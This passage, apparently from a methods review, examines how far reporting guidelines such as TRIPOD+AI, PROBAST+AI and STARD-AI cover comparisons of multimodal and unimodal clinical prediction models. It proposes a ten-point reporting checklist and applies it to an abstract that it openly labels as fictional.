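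A team could therefore satisfy every item of TRIPOD+AI with one fused model and no comparator, because Collins and colleagues set out how to report a study and leave the choice of analysis to researchers. A team with one cohort could also give a single overall figure for missing data, rather than one for each modality. Item 20b covers the amount of missing data "for each data source or setting". Although "data source" could be read as modality, the checklist's examples are trials, cohorts and registries.

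PROBAST+AI deals well with several problems that can distort a comparison, with questions about leakage, predictors that doctors wouldn't yet have at the time of prediction, calibration and net benefit. However, Moons and colleagues advise assessors to rate each model separately. Two models could both get good ratings even if the team spent far more effort tuning one of them. The difference in their performance would then be weak evidence of what the added modality contributes.

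STARD-AI treats the whole AI system as one "index test", the test whose accuracy the study measures, so a network that combines a scan with blood data counts as a single test. FUTURE-AI (Lekadir and colleagues) comes closest to requiring a clinical baseline, because a risk score that doctors already use could count as standard practice in the comparison it recommends. It also recommends testing whether a tool improves on current care, including its costs and benefits. A fused model could do well in both comparisons without anyone finding out which modality was responsible.

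Some older standards for a single type of data go further. REMARK, a guideline for studies of tumour markers, requires authors to report the marker's effect in an analysis that also includes the standard prognostic variables, whether or not those variables are statistically significant. This analysis comes close to testing whether the marker adds information, but REMARK doesn't require authors to report the change in AUC or C-index. The Radiomics Quality Score, which rates studies that extract numerical features from scans, gives 2 of its 36 points for comparing the model with the current standard method, such as tumour staging.

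### Three gaps in the guidance

Wang (2026), in *What a Multimodal Result Establishes*, listed ten things to check in a multimodal claim and looked for each in the complete item lists of FUTURE-AI, PROBAST+AI and STARD-AI. Six had a matching item. For robustness to a missing modality, Wang found only a neighbouring item about something else. The other three had no match in any of the documents:

- Modality ablation, which means removing a modality to find out what it contributed.
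- Claim provenance, which is whether a reader can trace a statement the model generates back to the evidence for it.
- Contradiction handling, which is what happens when two modalities are each clear but disagree.

Wang says all three gaps arise because none of the documents treats the individual modality as a unit of analysis. The wording of the items in the table supports this. But the mapping is one author's, and someone else might choose ten different things to check or count FUTURE-AI's benchmarking recommendation as partial coverage of ablation.

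The gaps also apply to different kinds of study. Claim provenance applies to systems that write text, because a model that outputs only a risk produces no statements to trace. Contradictions between data types can arise in any model that combines them. Restrepo and colleagues created such contradictions deliberately by pairing chest X-rays with reports from patients who had the opposite diagnosis.

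No reporting guideline specific to multimodal models seems to exist yet. The EQUATOR Network's entry for TRIPOD+AI, last updated in January 2025, lists extensions for systematic reviews, clustered data and large language models. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, a later consensus framework for a test that combines several kinds of molecular data, directs researchers to TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST and STARD 2015.

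### What studies actually report

A new checklist would help only if researchers used it, and they often omit items that existing checklists cover. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, audited 177 studies that compared multimodal with unimodal models. An earlier systematic review supplied 81 of them, and the other 96 came from a sample of PubMed records published between January 2025 and September 2026. Feng used those 96 to estimate rates for all the eligible studies among the PubMed records.

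| What the study reported | Earlier studies | Recent studies (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for every data source | 69.1% | 46.0% |
| Uncertainty of the gain itself | 46.9% | 41.2% |
| Both models tested on outside data | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| Calibration | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| Net benefit or a similar decision analysis | 9.9% | 24.1% |
| Performance with a whole modality missing | 3.7% | 7.2% |
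| Cost or burden of the added test | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Predictions made and tested prospectively | 0% | 0% |

TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI both mention calibration and clinical utility or net benefit, yet only about a quarter of recent studies reported either. The rise in reporting of calibration could be due to chance, but the rise in reporting of decision analysis probably isn't. These reporting rates don't measure adherence to any particular checklist. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a scoring system for that. Some of the recent studies probably began before TRIPOD+AI appeared in April 2024.

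Researchers already have many checklists. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* lists at least 27 documents on healthcare AI and notes that the length of STARD-AI may discourage its use. Longer tools are also hard to apply to papers that omit basic details. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the older version of PROBAST, partly because a full PROBAST+AI assessment would mostly have recorded missing information rather than demonstrated bias.

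Some evidence suggests, however, that authors report calibration and decision curves when their field expects them. In Feng's audit, 13 studies had titles that named a radiomics model or a nomogram (a chart for calculating risk by hand). Of these, 62% reported calibration and 69% a decision curve, compared with 20% and 15% of the other studies. The Radiomics Quality Score awards points for both, which may partly explain the difference. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter.

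Leaving out a comparator can also make a new test look much better than it is. The average gain in AUC was 0.046 in studies that had a separate model for every data source and 0.080 in the rest. To see whether missing comparators could explain the difference, Feng took 78 studies with a complete set of unimodal models and calculated the gain they would have reported with fewer. If each team had built just one unimodal model, for a source chosen at random, the average gain would have been about 0.081. If each had left out its strongest unimodal model, the average gain would have been 0.108. Missing comparators could therefore account for the whole difference between the two groups of studies, though the groups may differ in other ways.

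For this reason, I think the guidance should include an item on comparators. Adding it to the existing checklists, as Wang recommends for all three gaps, seems better than publishing another checklist.

Feng's criterion requires a model for each data source, but the new item would have to require more. A study with three modalities can meet the criterion without training a model on any pair of them, so it can't show what one modality adds to the other two. A study with two sources, which was typical in the audit, covers every combination if it meets the criterion, because the two unimodal models and the fused model are the complete set. However, a study that compares clinical data with clinical data plus a scan fails the criterion because it has no scan-only model, even though this is the comparison a hospital needs most.

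### The evidence each claim needs

Researchers' conclusions depended little on their evidence. Feng estimates that in 88% of recent studies, researchers claimed that their model was potentially useful or would improve care. Among studies with neither a decision analysis nor a prospective test, the figure was 86%.

The next table matches four common claims to the evidence for each. It combines the methods described in earlier sections, and no standards body has endorsed it.

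| Claim | Evidence needed | Weaker evidence that authors often give |
|---|---|---|
| "It adds information" | Models trained with and without the modality on the same patients, compared on new patients, with a stated baseline and an interval for the difference | The modality's AUC on its own, or its share of the credit |
| "The model uses it" | The change in the final model's output and performance after masking the modality, with at least two substitutes | Attention weights |
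| "The modalities interact" | The size of the interaction on a stated scale, and the fall in performance when it is removed | A fused model that beats unimodal ones, or a design that could learn interactions |
| "The test is worth doing" | Calibration, net benefit over the clinical baseline on outside patients, and the test's cost and burden | A higher AUC, or a net reclassification index |

A study can support one of these claims without supporting the others. For example, it might show that a scan adds information even though its own fused model does not use the scan, as happened with the collapsed tumour model in Gapp and colleagues' experiments.

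InterSHAP and EMAP can support a claim that modalities interact in the model. A study that claims they interact in patients must also test for the interaction in the patients' data, and preferably repeat the test in another cohort.

Even good retrospective evidence can't fully establish that a test is worth doing. Net benefit is calculated as if doctors acted on every prediction at a given threshold, but they may not. None of the 177 studies in Feng's audit tested a model prospectively, yet an estimated 32% of those with a decision curve included a claim that the model would improve care, compared with 6.5% of those without one.

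### A ten-point checklist

This checklist is also a synthesis and has no official status. The official documents already include calibration, net benefit and external testing, but the items on combinations, masking and scale are mostly new.

1. **Patients per modality.** Give the number of patients and events for each modality, and for the group that has all of them.
2. **Missingness.** For each modality, report how often it was missing, why, and how the model handled the gap. Report performance with the whole modality absent if that could happen in practice. If doctors chose who had the test, explain whether the model could learn from that choice.
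3. **Every combination.** Report the performance of all 2ᵏ − 1 models, with an interval for each difference that the paper interprets. With too many modalities to train every model, report at least the clinical baseline, each modality added to it, and the full model with each modality left out in turn.
4. **Comparator.** List every variable in the baseline and explain how the team chose it. Print the baseline's AUC beside the gain. In Feng's audit, the median gain was 0.127 when the comparator had an AUC of 0.70 or less, and 0.023 when it was above 0.90.
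5. **Masking substitute.** State what replaced the masked modality, and repeat the analysis with another substitute.
6. **Scale.** Say whether the team measured interactions in probabilities, log-odds or the log of the risk. For Shapley values, name the performance measure and the starting point.
7. **Seeds.** Give the number of training runs and the spread of results between them, for the modality shares as well as the AUC.
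8. **Calibration.** Show a calibration plot for the baseline and the fused model in the same patients.
9. **Net benefit.** Plot both models over the range of thresholds that doctors consider reasonable, along with treating everyone and treating no one.
10. **External test.** Test the baseline as well as the fused model at a new site.

Not every study needs to report all ten items. For example, a team that makes no claim about reliance or interactions can leave out the masking substitute, and a team that used only regressions has no random seeds to report.

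A heart-valve example shows how much depends on the comparator. Idakwo, Strote and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal to multimodal*, reviewed 195 studies of machine learning for valve disease. Only 16 used multimodal models, and 11 of those compared them with unimodal models in the same patients. One study predicted death in people with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart:

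| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Clinical data | 0.689 |
| Clinical data + 15 measurements that radiologists took from CT scans | 0.723 |
| Clinical data + raw CT images | 0.725 |

The gain from CT is 0.036 over clinical data alone and 0.002 over clinical data with the radiologists' measurements. A hospital deciding whether to scan these patients needs the larger figure. If its radiologists already take the measurements, the smaller figure estimates what it would gain from a network that analyzes the images directly.

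Idakwo and colleagues count the model with the radiologists' measurements as unimodal because all its inputs are in one table. They report the gain from CT as 0.2%, and a reader who saw only that figure might conclude that CT scans are nearly useless for predicting death in these patients.

### The checklist applied to an invented abstract

The following abstract is fictional. It covers all 13 items of the TRIPOD+AI checklist for abstracts, at least briefly.

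> Development and internal validation of a multimodal network to predict heart failure in adults with high blood pressure
>
> Earlier treatment might prevent heart failure in some people with high blood pressure. We aimed to develop and internally validate a model that predicts heart failure within five years. We used hospital records of adults with high blood pressure and no earlier heart failure who attended one clinic between 2012 and 2018. A neural network with attention layers combined heart MRI, 249 blood metabolites and a polygenic score. We trained it on a random 80% of patients and measured its AUC in the other 20%. Of 1,240 patients, 96 developed heart failure. The network reached an AUC of 0.87 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.97), compared with 0.81 for MRI, 0.72 for metabolites and 0.61 for the polygenic score. MRI received 58% of the attention, metabolites 31% and the polygenic score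 11%. All three modalities add information, and the network could guide preventive treatment by capturing their interactions. The study is registered in the national study registry (no. 00000).

| Checklist item | Reported? | What is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per modality | Partly | How many patients had each modality, and how many had all three |
| Missingness | No | How often each test was missing, and what the network did about it |
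| Every combination | Partly | The three pairs, and intervals for the differences |
| Comparator | No | Any model built from routine clinical data |
| Masking substitute | No | Any masking at all |
| Scale | No | Any measurement of interactions |
| Seeds | No | The number of training runs and the spread between them |
| Calibration | No | Any comparison of predicted and observed risks |
| Net benefit | No | A treatment threshold and the results at that threshold |
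| External test | No | Patients from another hospital |

The abstract contains all four claims from the earlier table, and the evidence for each is weak. The test group has 248 patients, of whom about 19 would have developed heart failure. The fused network's AUC is 0.06 higher than that of MRI alone. Even if the errors in the two AUCs had a correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval for this gain would run from about −0.03 to 0.15, so the other two modalities may have added nothing to MRI.

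Showing that all three data types add information also requires results for the missing pairs. If MRI and metabolites together reached 0.87, for example, the polygenic score would have added nothing to them.

Omitting the clinical baseline is more serious. A clinic that treats high blood pressure has each patient's age, blood pressure and kidney function, and it can order an NT-proBNP test for heart failure. Readers can't tell from the abstract whether a model with those inputs would do as well as the network, or whether MRI would improve considerably on that model.

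The attention percentages aren't evidence of how much the fused network relies on each data type, and its higher AUC isn't evidence that the data types interact. Without calibration or a treatment threshold, a doctor couldn't use the predictions to decide whom to treat.

An abstract has little space, and the full paper might supply much of what is absent here. The table is therefore a list of things to look for in the paper, not a reason to dismiss it. But the authors could have replaced the sentence on attention with a more useful one:

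> Adding MRI to age, sex, blood pressure and routine blood tests raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.84 (gain 0.04, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) in 248 test patients, 19 of whom developed heart failure.

This sentence names the comparator and gives the size of the gain, its uncertainty and the number of events it is based on. Had the authors reported these invented numbers this way, they could not have concluded that MRI definitely adds information.
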